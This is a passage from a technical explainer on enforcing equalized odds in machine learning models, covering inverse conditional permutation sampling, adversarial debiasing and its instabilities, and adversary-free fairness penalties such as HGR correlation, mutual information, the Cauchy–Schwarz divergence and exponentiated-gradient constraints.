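Ten people already have more than 3.6 million possible orderings, so a developer cannot calculate the probability of each one for a realistic dataset. Lai and Guan adapt a sampler by Berrett and colleagues that needs only ratios of probabilities. It leaves the attributes in place and moves the outcomes:

1. Start from some initial assignment of outcomes to attributes.
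2. Divide the n cases at random into pairs, leaving one case out if n is odd.
3. For each pair (i, j), calculate the odds of swapping their outcomes:

   odds = q(Y_j | A_i) q(Y_i | A_j) / [q(Y_i | A_i) q(Y_j | A_j)],

   where Y_i and Y_j are the outcomes currently assigned to A_i and A_j.
4. Swap each pair independently with probability odds / (1 + odds).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds.
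6. Apply the inverse of the final ordering to A. Each person keeps their original Y and Ŷ and receives a new attribute, Ã.

The sum over all orderings appears in both the numerator and denominator of each ratio, so it cancels. A round requires at most four density values per pair, and the sampler can process all pairs in parallel.

Take again the two people with A = 0 and 2 and Y = 0.5 and 1.5, where Y given A is normal with mean A and variance 1. The density of y given a is proportional to exp(−(y − a)²/2). In the current assignment, each outcome is 0.5 away from its mean, so the product of the densities is proportional to

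exp(−0.125) × exp(−0.125) = exp(−0.25).

After a swap, each outcome would be 1.5 away from its mean, and the product would be proportional to

exp(−1.125) × exp(−1.125) = exp(−2.25).

The odds of swapping are exp(−2.25) / exp(−0.25) = e⁻² ≈ 0.135, and the probability is 0.135 / 1.135 ≈ 0.12. This matches the CP result in the table above, although the calculation did not use the fact that 90% of people have A = 0.

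If the pair had started the other way round, the odds of swapping would have been e² ≈ 7.4 and the probability about 0.88. The chance of ending with the observed assignment is therefore 88% from either starting point, and one round is enough for two people. Larger datasets take more rounds. If the sampler starts from the real assignment and stops too early, the copy will resemble A too closely and hide part of the violation.

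For normal outcomes with variance σ², the odds simplify to

exp(−(A_j − A_i)(Y_j − Y_i) / σ²).

Two people with the same outcome swap attribute values with probability one half, however different those values are. As σ² shrinks, A and Y become more tightly linked, and people with different outcomes rarely swap. The copy then stays close to A, which is correct because if Y determined A completely, every prediction would satisfy equalized odds.

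### Estimating the density of Y given A

For numerical outcomes, Lai and Guan use a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network model that represents a complicated distribution by applying a series of reversible steps to a standard normal variable Z. The parameters of these steps depend on A. Because each step is reversible, the density of the result can be calculated from the density of Z.

For a single outcome, the basic version of such a step is a shift and a stretch:

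Y = m(A) + s(A) × Z,

where neural networks calculate m and s. The density is then

q(y | a) = φ((y − m(a)) / s(a)) / s(a),

where φ is the standard normal density. Adding more steps of this kind produces another shift and stretch, so the basic version always treats Y as normal given A, though its mean and spread can vary with A in complicated ways. It would fit poorly if outcomes were strongly skewed even among people with the same attributes, as medical costs often are. A developer should therefore compare the fitted density with held-out outcomes before using it to make copies.

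The flow's output must be continuous, but its inputs can be of any type. This suits ICP, which uses sex, race and age only as inputs. With CP or conditional randomization, the flow would have to output them.

When Y is a class, a classifier that estimates the probability of each outcome from A serves the same purpose. Lai and Guan use a neural network with 64 hidden nodes. Suppose the classifier estimates a repayment probability of 60% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. For a repayer in group 1 and a non-repayer in group 2, the current assignment has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the swapped assignment has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The odds of swapping are therefore 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29, which is a probability of 22%.

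Estimates of q are never exact, so the copies are only approximately valid. Lai and Guan bound the resulting error in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They adapt a result by Berrett and colleagues, which for CP limits the distance between the real data and the permuted data to

the sum over all n cases of TV(estimated q(· | Y_i), true q(· | Y_i)),

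where q is the density of A given Y. The bound for ICP has the same form, with the density of Y given A. ICP therefore has the smaller bound whenever the estimate of Y given A is more accurate on average than the estimate of A given Y.

Comparing the bounds is a useful guide, but the method with the larger bound could still produce better copies. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information about the actual error. With 500 cases, even an average error of 0.01 per case gives a bound of 5. The bounds also count harmless errors. If CP's estimate is too high by the same factor for every 40-year-old, whatever their outcome, that factor appears in every ordering and cancels. Lai and Guan present the analysis as heuristic, and they also measured the quality of the permutations in simulations.

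ICP may not be the better choice for a single yes-or-no attribute. In that case, an ordinary classifier can estimate A given Y, since there is only one probability to estimate for each value of Y. Estimating Y given A requires estimating the full outcome distribution in both groups, which can be harder if the outcome is skewed or has many zeros. ICP has a clearer advantage when there are many attributes or when their types differ.

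### Shuffling within outcome classes

If Y takes only a few values, the developer can shuffle A among people with the same outcome and doesn't need a density model. This works because, under equalized odds, every assignment of the observed attributes within such a group is equally probable. Berrett and colleagues describe this as a simple and well-known solution for categorical conditioning variables, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives a valid test of conditional independence from it.

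In the lending example, the bank would shuffle the group labels among the 90 repayers and, separately, among the 110 non-repayers. Shuffling works just as well when A combines sex, race and age, because these three values stay together for each person.

Three of the four datasets that Lai and Guan use have yes-or-no outcomes, so this method would have worked on those three. One is the income dataset for which they found conditional randomization impractical. On the other two, their version of FDL drew A from its observed frequencies given Y. This is the same as drawing with replacement from the values of A in each outcome class. Shuffling draws without replacement, but in large classes the results are nearly the same. So differences between FDL and FairICP on those two datasets are unlikely to come from a better way of copying A, unless the classifier behind ICP was inaccurate.

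Making these copies is difficult mainly when the outcome Y is continuous. If everyone has a different Y, each class contains one person, so shuffling A within classes leaves it unchanged. The real and artificial triples are then identical whether or not the model is fair.

A common workaround is to divide Y into bands and shuffle A within each band. Berrett and colleagues point out that this loses the guarantee, since independence given the exact outcome does not imply independence given the band. Suppose the two people with outcomes 0.5 and 1.5 fall into a band from 0 to 2. Shuffling swaps their attributes with probability 0.5, but the correct probability is 0.12. Within the band, people with A = 2 tend to have higher outcomes, so a perfect model (Ŷ = Y) tends to give them higher predictions. Shuffling removes this link between A and the predictions, so the comparison shows a violation where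 there is none.

Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer people to exchange attributes. Kim, Neykov and colleagues studied the same trade-off for statistical tests in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2022). Wide bands can cause false alarms, and narrow bands make real dependence harder to detect. Larger samples require narrower bands, because more data makes a small mismatch easier to detect. One of their solutions is to shuffle within narrow bands but calculate the test statistic over wider ones.

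Kim and colleagues also proved that the difficulty depends on how often two cases share the same value of the conditioning variable, whether that variable is continuous or discrete. An outcome with thousands of rarely repeated categories is therefore difficult in much the same way as a continuous one. With either kind of outcome, a developer has to assume that the relationship between A and Y changes smoothly with Y or that a density model describes it well.

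### What the FairICP theorem proves

The theorem in the published version of FairICP assumes that the sampler uses the true density of Y given A. Lai and Guan first prove that ICP produces a valid conditional permutation, meaning that Ã has the same distribution as A given the outcomes and the unordered list of attribute values. They then prove that if a model satisfies equalized odds, (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same distribution, where each symbol now stands for the column of all n values.

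This is enough for a valid test, since a fair model will rarely produce a large difference. Training pushes the two distributions together, so it relies on the converse, that a model satisfies equalized odds if the distributions match. An earlier version of the paper also stated a converse, but the published theorem leaves it out.

The proof by Romano and colleagues does not automatically apply to permuted copies, because it requires Ã to depend only on Y and independent noise, and a permuted copy also depends on the observed values of A. If the model violates equalized odds, those values contain some information about Ŷ, and the copy can retain some of it.

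For shuffling within classes, the size of this trace is easy to calculate. In a class with m people, each person keeps their own attribute with probability 1/m and otherwise receives that of another person, which is unrelated to their own prediction. Therefore

P(Ŷ, Ã | Y) = (1/m) × P(Ŷ, A | Y) + (1 − 1/m) × P(Ŷ | Y) × P(A | Y).

With 90 repayers, the copy keeps about 1% of the original dependence. If the real and artificial triples have the same distribution, the left side of the equation equals P(Ŷ, A | Y). When m is at least 2, the equation then reduces to P(Ŷ, A | Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(A | Y), which is equalized odds. Matching distributions therefore imply equalized odds in this case, and the remaining dependence only makes violations look slightly smaller than they are.

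A similar argument works for ICP with continuous outcomes if every attribute value is possible at every outcome and the distributions match jointly across all n cases. A discriminator that examines one triple at a time checks a weaker condition, although the trace should be small in a large dataset unless Y nearly determines A.

These results all apply to a fixed model. During training, however, the developer fits the model to the same cases that supply A and Y, so the model can match the two distributions on those cases and still violate equalized odds on new ones. Romano and colleagues therefore claim only that they expect equalized odds to hold approximately for future cases.

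## Training the predictor against an adversary

An adversary is a second model, trained alongside the predictor to detect dependence on A. The predictor is penalized more when the adversary succeeds. In the older design, the adversary predicts A and needs no comparison copies. In FDL and FairICP, the adversary is a discriminator that tries to distinguish real triples from triples in which a copy replaces A. Both designs are based on generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce realistic images by training an image generator against a classifier.

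### An adversary that predicts the attribute

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, feed the predictor's output into an adversary that estimates A. For a yes-or-no outcome, the adversary must receive the predicted probability, because the final decision gives no gradient to train on. If A is categorical, the adversary outputs a probability for each value of A. Its loss L_A is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to a person's actual value of A.

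The adversary's inputs determine which fairness condition the training enforces. The adversary receives only the prediction Ŷ for demographic parity, and both Ŷ and the true label Y for equalized odds.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, group 1 has 60 repayers and group 2 has 30. Suppose a model predicts repayment perfectly. An adversary with no inputs does best by giving each group probability 1/2, for a loss of 0.693. If it receives Ŷ, it can give group 1 a probability of 2/3 among approved applicants and 4/11 among rejected ones, which lowers the loss to 0.647. Training therefore penalises the perfect model, as demographic parity requires. An adversary that receives Y can reach 0.647 whatever the model predicts, and perfect predictions give it no further information about the group, so they incur no penalty.

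### The predictor's update

Write g for the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and h for the gradient of L_A with respect to the same weights, which affect L_A through Ŷ. At each step, Zhang and colleagues move the adversary's weights to lower L_A, and move the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − αh,

where proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h is the part of g that lies along h, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

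The first term lowers the prediction loss and the last one raises L_A. The projection prevents a step that improves the predictions from also helping the adversary. For example, if g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0), α = 1 and the step size η is small, then without the projection the predictor's weights change by −η(2, 1), which lowers the prediction loss by about 7η and L_A by 2η. With the projection, they change by −η(−1, 1), which raises L_A by η and the prediction loss by 2η.

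With the projection, each small step raises L_A by about ηα|h|², whatever g is. If the adversary stays close to its optimum, L_A keeps rising until h vanishes, so α mainly affects how fast the predictor approaches independence. Minimising an ordinary weighted sum instead stops at a compromise where g = αh. The projected update does not generally follow the gradient of any fixed objective, and *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (2026) calls it a heuristic for combining gradients.

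Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated example for demographic parity. The sensitive attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are A itself and a noisy measurement u whose mean is A. Ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7A), where σ converts a number into a probability. With the adversary, it learned roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6). The negative weight on A cancels the information about A in u, since u − A has the same distribution in both groups.

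Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, had already developed a similar method for particle physics, where a classifier's output should not depend on unknown experimental conditions. They leave out the projection and use a single value function,

prediction loss − λ × L_A,

which the predictor's training minimises and the adversary's training maximises. Each round takes K gradient steps for the adversary and then one for the predictor. For independence given Y, they train the adversary only on cases with a chosen value of Y. This works for outcome classes, but a continuous outcome needs Y as an input.

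### A discriminator that separates real triples from copies

In FDL and FairICP, the discriminator D receives a triple and outputs the probability that it is real. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, the first version of the FairICP paper, write its loss as

L_d = −average of log D(Ŷ, A, Y) − average of log(1 − D(Ŷ, Ã, Y)).

The prediction loss L_f is the cross-entropy or, for a numerical outcome in their experiments, the mean squared error. The value function combines the two losses:

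V = (1 − μ) L_f − μ L_d.

Training looks for the predictor that minimises V when the discriminator maximises it. The FairICP algorithm alternates between the two models:

1. Make a fresh copy Ã of the attributes of the training cases, using ICP.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and take N_g gradient steps that lower L_d.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and take N_g gradient steps that lower (1 − μ) L_f − μ L_d by changing the predictor.
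4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for T rounds, then keep the predictor.

Making a fresh copy in each round keeps the discriminator from memorising a single copy. In step 3, Ŷ appears in both the real and the artificial triples, so changing the predictor changes both distributions, whereas an image generator can change only the artificial one.

FDL follows the same steps, but draws Ã by conditional randomization and adds a covariance penalty to step 3. It also replaces −L_d in that step with the discriminator's loss under swapped labels:

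−average of log D(Ŷ, Ã, Y) − average of log(1 − D(Ŷ, A, Y)).

The two versions push the predictor in nearly the same direction when D is close to 1/2, but they differ when D is close to 0 or 1. If D is close to 1 for a real triple, log D is almost flat and contributes little to the gradient, while −log(1 − D) is steep. The algorithm printed by Romano and colleagues omits the minus signs from both models' log terms. An implementation has to restore them, or each gradient step would make the discriminator worse.

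The discriminator takes A as an input and outputs a single probability, so it can handle sex, race and age together, whereas an adversary that predicts A has to output their joint distribution. However, the discriminator needs accurate copies of A.

### What the penalties measure when the adversary is optimal

Suppose the predictor is fixed and an adversary that receives Ŷ and Y has reached its lowest possible cross-entropy. It then outputs the true probabilities of A given Ŷ and Y, and its loss equals the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ, Y), the average uncertainty about A that remains. Without Ŷ, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Y). The difference is the conditional mutual information,

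I(Ŷ; A | Y) = H(A | Y) − H(A | Ŷ, Y),

which is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds. The predictor cannot change H(A | Y), so raising the adversary's loss is the same as lowering the mutual information. *FR-Train* (2020) proves the equivalent statement that the mutual information is H(A | Y) plus the highest average log-probability an adversary can reach.

For the discriminator, let p be the probability of a triple in the real data and q its probability in the data with copies. The triple contributes −p log D − q log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = p / (p + q). Substituting this into L_d gives

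L_d = log 4 − 2 × JSD(p, q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) equals ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) over draws from p. It is 0 if the two distributions are equal and at most log 2. When they are equal, D is 1/2 everywhere and each of the two parts of the loss is log 2, so the total is log 4, or about 1.386. Software that averages over all triples, instead of adding the two parts, reports half of this, 0.693.

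If the copies are exact, I(Ŷ; A | Y) equals KL(p‖q), so the two designs measure the distance between the same distributions in different ways. For small violations, 2 × JSD is about half the mutual information.

For example, suppose the bank's model approves 80% of repayers in group 1 and 60% in group 2, and 10% of non-repayers in each group.

| Lowest possible loss | Equalized odds holds | 80% and 60% of repayers approved |
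|---|---|---|
| Adversary that predicts A from Ŷ and Y | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Discriminator | 1.386 | 1.381 |

A gap of 20 percentage points among repayers changes the losses by only 0.010 and 0.005. Small errors in the adversary can easily hide changes this small. For example, a discriminator that outputs 0.55 for every triple has a loss of 1.396, which is further from log 4 than the optimal discriminator's loss. The small changes also help explain why developers often need a μ close to 1. At μ = 0.5, removing this gap lowers V only if it raises prediction loss by less than 0.005, while at μ = 0.9 the limit is 0.044.

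The loss at chance for an adversary that predicts A is H(A | Y), and the developer has to estimate it, for instance by training the adversary without Ŷ. A discriminator's loss at chance is always log 4.

The first version of the FairICP paper also gives the lowest value that V could reach, (1 − μ) H(Y | X) − μ log 4. Lai and Guan proved that a predictor that reaches this value is both optimal for accuracy and fair. Louppe and colleagues have a similar result for their value function. Usually no such predictor exists, and training ends in a compromise between accuracy and independence. Louppe and colleagues note that several compromises may then score equally well, some more accurate and others more independent. Two runs with the same weight can therefore produce different compromises even if both succeed.

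### What a weak or narrow adversary misses

All of these results require an optimal adversary. A discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for every triple has a loss of log 4 (about 1.386), the same as an optimal discriminator facing a fair predictor. Its output does not depend on Ŷ, so the penalty has no gradient and the predictor trains as if μ were 0. A loss near 1.386 during training is therefore evidence of fairness only if the developer knows that the discriminator can detect violations.

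An adversary's form can also limit what it detects. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, Zhang and colleagues use a simple adversary that pushes the predicted probability Ŷ towards 0 or 1 to give s, then estimates A from a weighted sum of s, sY and s(1 − Y), plus a constant. They consider this powerful enough to detect any departure from equalized odds. But the formula has no term for Y alone, so when s is near 0 its estimate is nearly the same for both outcomes, and the adversary has to infer Y partly from the prediction.

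In the lending example, if s is exactly 0 or 1, this adversary can reach a loss of 0.647 when the model's predictions are perfect and about 0.670 when the model approves a random half of applicants. Both models satisfy equalized odds, but the penalty favours the random one, much as a penalty based on a demographic parity adversary would. This may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues' models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds before the researchers adjusted the training.

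For a continuous attribute, the adversary commonly predicts a single number and minimises the squared error. Its best output is the average of A given Ŷ and Y. The predictor can then remove the whole penalty by making this average independent of Ŷ, even if the spread or shape of A's distribution still depends on Ŷ.

Suppose that, among people with the same outcome, half are 40 years old, a quarter are 20 and a quarter are 60. A model gives every 40-year-old a score of 0.2 and everyone else 0.8. The average age is 40 at both scores, so an adversary that minimizes mean squared error guesses 40 for everyone. Its error is 200, the same as if the model ignored age. An adversary that predicts probabilities for the three ages would detect the dependence, because using the score would lower its cross-entropy loss from 1.04 to 0.35.

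According to Zhang and colleagues, using squared error is equivalent to assuming that A is normal with a fixed variance, and if the adversary is also linear in Ŷ and Y, training removes only the linear relationship between Ŷ and A given Y. Louppe and colleagues avoid the problem by using a mixture density network, which outputs the means, standard deviations and weights of several normal distributions. In their simulated example, the network combined five normal distributions, enough to represent two separate peaks or a changing spread.

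Some applications need only the weaker condition. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) deals with predictions that later replace measured outcomes in a statistical analysis, where the prediction errors should have roughly zero covariance with a variable of interest. When α was too small, training mostly minimised the squared prediction error and left the bias in place.

### How training goes wrong

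Gradient steps for two models with opposing losses may not converge. To see why in a simplified example, let x be the difference between two groups' average predictions, and let u be the adversary's weight on the prediction. Suppose the adversary's improvement over chance is xu − u²/2. Its best choice is u = x, which gives an improvement of x²/2, so training against an optimal adversary would move x smoothly towards 0.

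Suppose both models take small gradient steps from x = 1 and u = 0, ignoring the prediction loss. The predictor lowers x as long as u is positive. But u lags behind x and is still positive when x reaches 0, so the difference overshoots and favours the other group. With equal step sizes, x falls to −0.16 before it rises again. If the adversary's steps are a tenth the size of the predictor's, x falls to −0.60. If they are at least four times as large as the predictor's, x does not overshoot.

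In training, oscillation appears as losses that repeatedly rise and fall, and as results that change a lot with the number of epochs (passes through the training data). An adversary that lags behind the predictor can also have a loss near chance only because the predictor has changed since the adversary last adapted to it. The developer can check for this by pausing the predictor and continuing to train the adversary. If the adversary's loss drops, the earlier loss made the predictor look more independent of the sensitive attribute than it was.

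The opposite problem is an adversary that is too strong. It may fit accidental patterns in a small training set, and the predictor then loses accuracy by removing dependence that isn't real. When this happens, the prediction loss rises sharply, and the adversary's loss is much lower on training cases than on new ones. In the FairICP version of the loss, a discriminator whose outputs are very close to 0 or 1 can also leave almost no gradient. This should be rare when the copies are good, because real and copied triples overlap heavily. In the lending example, the optimal D stays between 0.43 and 0.60 for repayers and is 0.5 for everyone else.

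A large penalty can also make the predictor collapse to a constant. The signs are that Ŷ barely varies and that the prediction loss is no lower than it would be if the model predicted the average outcome for everyone. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if both models converge, their adversary predicts the sensitive attribute no better with Ŷ than without it. The theorem doesn't rule out collapse, because a constant prediction satisfies its conclusion. One of those assumptions is that L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is not true of most neural networks.

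Even if both losses look stable, the predictor may have removed only the dependence that this adversary could detect. To check, the developer can freeze the predictor and train a new adversary, preferably one with more capacity, on cases not used in the original training. If the new adversary's loss on a further set of cases is below chance level, some dependence remains. The further set is needed because a flexible adversary can beat chance on its training cases by memorising them.

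### Remedies

One remedy is pre-training. Louppe and colleagues start from a classifier already trained for accuracy. Romano and colleagues, who ran adversarial debiasing as a baseline, trained the predictor and the adversary separately for a few epochs before alternating between them. This makes the penalty informative from the first alternating round. In Louppe and colleagues' example, the classifier lost accuracy at first as the adversary's loss rose, then regained some of it. The adversary's loss approached 1.419, the entropy of the standard normal attribute, which is the loss expected when the classifier's output reveals nothing about that attribute.

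Another remedy is to give the adversary several gradient steps, K, per round so that it stays close to its optimum. Louppe and colleagues recommend a sufficiently high K, but note that nobody had proved convergence for a finite K. FDL and FairICP instead give both models the same number of steps, N_g. With the 40 to 80 steps that Romano and colleagues considered for FDL, the discriminator has time to improve, but the predictor then takes as many steps against a fixed discriminator. A developer who sees oscillation could try fewer steps or a smaller step size for the predictor alone. More steps also take longer, and Lai and Guan report that adversarial training already accounts for most of FairICP's computing time.

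Zhang and colleagues instead increased the penalty over time, setting α = √t at step t. They reduced the predictor's step size η in proportion to 1/t to avoid divergence. After 10,000 steps, α is 100 but αη is a hundredth of its initial value. They tested this on the Adult dataset of US census records, using logistic regression to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
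|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither of the remaining gaps between men and women was statistically significant. The gap in false negatives narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. Zhang and colleagues trained each model once, so the table does not show how much results vary between runs. They also warn that the method is "hard to get right" and that poor settings quickly make training diverge.

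To make training more stable, Romano and colleagues add a covariance penalty to the predictor's objective:

μγ × ‖cov(Ŷ, A) − cov(Ŷ, Ã)‖²,

where γ is a second weight. Under equalized odds, the two covariances are equal in the population. They don't have to be zero, because Ŷ and A can both be related to Y. In the lending example with approval rates of 80% and 60%, coding group 1 as A = 1 and group 2 as A = 0 gives a covariance of 0.0675 for the real groups and 0.0475 for the copy. The penalty acts on the difference of 0.02.

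This difference does not depend on the discriminator, so it gives the predictor a useful gradient even when the discriminator has learned nothing. But it detects only some violations. With exact copies, the difference equals the covariance between Ŷ and A given Y, averaged over outcomes. This average can be zero for a model that favours group 1 among repayers and group 2 among non-repayers, or for one whose predictions differ between groups only in spread. The covariance penalty therefore cannot replace the discriminator, but Romano and colleagues report that it makes their method less sensitive to hyperparameters. The FairICP algorithm does not include it.

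Recent papers mostly combine these remedies. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing between several treatments, adds a covariance penalty and an adversary to its main loss. It trains the two models alternately, each with its own Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for every weight. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) pre-trains its models and then adjusts the penalty weight during adversarial training. It also compares optimisers, because the choice affects training and the resulting fairness. *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm* replaces Zhang and colleagues' update with a general algorithm for minimax problems, in which one side minimises what the other maximises.

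Stability is still a problem, however. In the 2025 experiments in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, adversarial debiasing varied in accuracy more than twice as much as two penalties without an adversary, probably because adversarial debiasing is harder to optimise. The published version of FairICP also leaves more stable training to future work and suggests that kernel-based measures could replace the discriminator.

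## Enforcing the same condition without an adversary

Adversarial training can oscillate, and a weak adversary can leave dependence in place while its loss looks normal. A developer can avoid both problems by measuring dependence with a formula, stating the condition as a constraint, reweighting the training data, or correcting the outputs of a finished model. Most of these methods handle fewer types of attribute and outcome than a discriminator does, and some of the published comparisons measure a condition other than equalized odds.

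### Penalties that measure dependence directly

Ordinary correlation can be zero for dependent variables. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation avoids this by allowing any transformation of the two variables:

HGR(Ŷ, A) = the largest value of corr(f(Ŷ), g(A)) over all functions f and g.

The maximal correlation between Ŷ and A lies between 0 and 1, and *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it is 0 if and only if the variables are independent. Suppose Ŷ and A are dependent. Then some set of predictions and some set of attribute values occur together more or less often than they would by chance. If f equals 1 on the first set and 0 elsewhere, and g does the same for the second set, then f(Ŷ) and g(A) are correlated. If the correlation is negative, changing the sign of f makes it positive, so the maximal correlation is above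 0.

In the earlier example, a model gave every 40-year-old a score of 0.2 and all 20- and 60-year-olds a score of 0.8. The ordinary correlation between score and age was zero. With g(A) = 1 for 40-year-olds and 0 for everyone else, the correlation between the score and g(A) is −1, so HGR is 1.

Searching over all functions at every training step is impractical. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, replace HGR with an upper bound that has a gradient. For discrete variables, the bound is

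HGR² ≤ χ² = Σ P(ŷ, a)² / [P(ŷ) P(a)] − 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs of prediction and attribute value. The two sides are equal if either variable takes only two values. For equalized odds, every probability becomes conditional on Y = y, and the penalty averages the result over outcomes. Among the 90 repayers in the lending example, approval rates of 80% and 60% give χ² = 0.045 and HGR = 0.21.

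Mary and colleagues estimate the penalty on mini-batches, the small samples used to train neural networks, and test it with both binary and continuous attributes. For a continuous outcome, the estimate involves the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, so it needs larger batches or more smoothing. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) instead writes the maximal correlation as a minimax problem and leaves continuous attributes to future work. Some other implementations train neural networks to find f and g, and these networks effectively act as an adversary.

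HGR can cover several attributes at once, because g can take all of them as inputs. But a mini-batch rarely contains enough cases to estimate their joint distribution. A natural workaround is to average the penalties computed separately for each attribute. For the earlier classifier that accepts only black men and white women, this average is zero, but HGR with both attributes as inputs is 1, because a function of both can match the classifier's decisions exactly.

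If all variables are discrete, a developer can estimate the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y) from counts. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues treat each combination of attributes as one group and compute the estimate from the group sizes in a mini-batch and the model's predicted probabilities. They prefer counts partly because some of the usual neural estimates are lower bounds, which can understate the dependence. The method accepts outcomes with more than two classes, but every batch needs enough people from every group, and in their image dataset women without the label "chubby" outnumber women with it by hundreds to one. Their formula for equalized odds is a weighted sum of the mutual information between Ŷ and A among people with Y = 0 and among people with Y = 1. Their experiments covered demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy, but not equalized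 odds.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty and its comparison with an adversary

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compares the distributions of predictions in two groups. If p and q are their densities, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is

D(p, q) = −log[(∫ p q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²)].

It is zero only when p and q are equal. For yes-or-no decisions the integrals become sums, so approval rates of 80% and 60% give −log[0.56² / (0.68 × 0.52)] ≈ 0.12. For scores, the estimate uses a similarity that is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let s₁₁ and s₂₂ be the average similarities within each group, and s₁₂ the average across groups. Then

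estimated D = log s₁₁ + log s₂₂ − 2 log s₁₂.

Computing this penalty takes one comparison per pair of cases in the batch and doesn't require training a second model. For several attributes, the developer can penalise dependence on all of them jointly or add up separate penalties. Adding separate penalties, like averaging HGR, can miss dependence on a combination of attributes.

The paper reports tests of several methods on the Adult census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The figures below are percentages, shown as mean ± standard deviation.

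| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Difference in average predictions | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| HGR, neural estimate | 80.13 ± 1.35 | 3.82 ± 0.84 | 6.82 ± 3.77 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.04 ± 0.51 | 2.13 ± 0.89 | 2.35 ± 1.15 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
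| Post-processing | 80.25 ± 0.83 | 5.75 ± 1.67 | 2.12 ± 1.44 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty looks far better than the adversary, but the adversarial run apparently failed. It left the gap in positive predictions almost the same as in the untreated model and widened the gap in true positive rates. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used an adversary to reach 84.5% accuracy on Adult with a gap in true positive rates of about one point. The comparison is therefore better evidence that adversarial training is hard to get right than that a working adversary would do worse than the penalty.

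The last column also measures equal opportunity, which ignores false positives. The penalty does not condition on Y, so it targets demographic parity. In a further test on Adult, the true positive rates for women and men were close, but the average predicted probability for high earners still differed by about 15 points between the two groups, so a small gap in decisions at one threshold can coexist with a large gap in scores.

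Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a penalty should match the condition the developer wants. The task was again to predict income with gender as the sensitive attribute, using a census dataset of 195,665 people. A method that penalised violations of equalized odds directly left gender gaps in average score of 0.4 points among people with the positive outcome and 0.3 among the rest, compared with 4.4 and 2.8 for Cauchy–Schwarz. Its gap in positive predictions was larger, at 5.8 points compared with 0.8 for Cauchy–Schwarz, as expected when base rates differ. A developer could also apply the Cauchy–Schwarz formula separately within each outcome class.

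### Constraints as a game over reweighted problems

With a penalty, the developer must search for the weight that produces an acceptable violation. With a constraint, the developer sets the acceptable violation in advance, for example by requiring that each group's true positive rate differ from the overall rate by at most two percentage points. In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues proposed the exponentiated-gradient reduction, which turns training under such constraints into a series of ordinary classification problems.

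Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe the method as a game between a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier on weighted cases.
2. The auditor measures how far the classifier violates each constraint, and raises the price of the most violated ones.
3. The new prices change the weights of the cases, and the learner trains again.
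4. The game stops when neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from different rounds.

In the lending example, suppose the bank approves 80% of the 60 repayers in group 1 and 60% of the 30 repayers in group 2. The auditor applies a penalty with weight λ to the amount by which group 2's true positive rate falls below the overall rate. Each additional correct decision lowers the misclassification rate by 1/200. Approving another repayer in group 2 also raises that group's true positive rate by 1/30 and the overall rate by 1/90, which lowers the penalty by λ/45. Approving another repayer in group 1 raises only the overall rate, which increases the penalty by λ/90.

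At λ = 0.1, a repayer in group 2 therefore counts as 1.44 cases and a repayer in group 1 as 0.78. The learner needs only these weights. If λ exceeds 0.45, the weight for a repayer in group 1 becomes negative, and the learner does better by rejecting the repayer. The algorithm can then reverse the label and use a positive weight.

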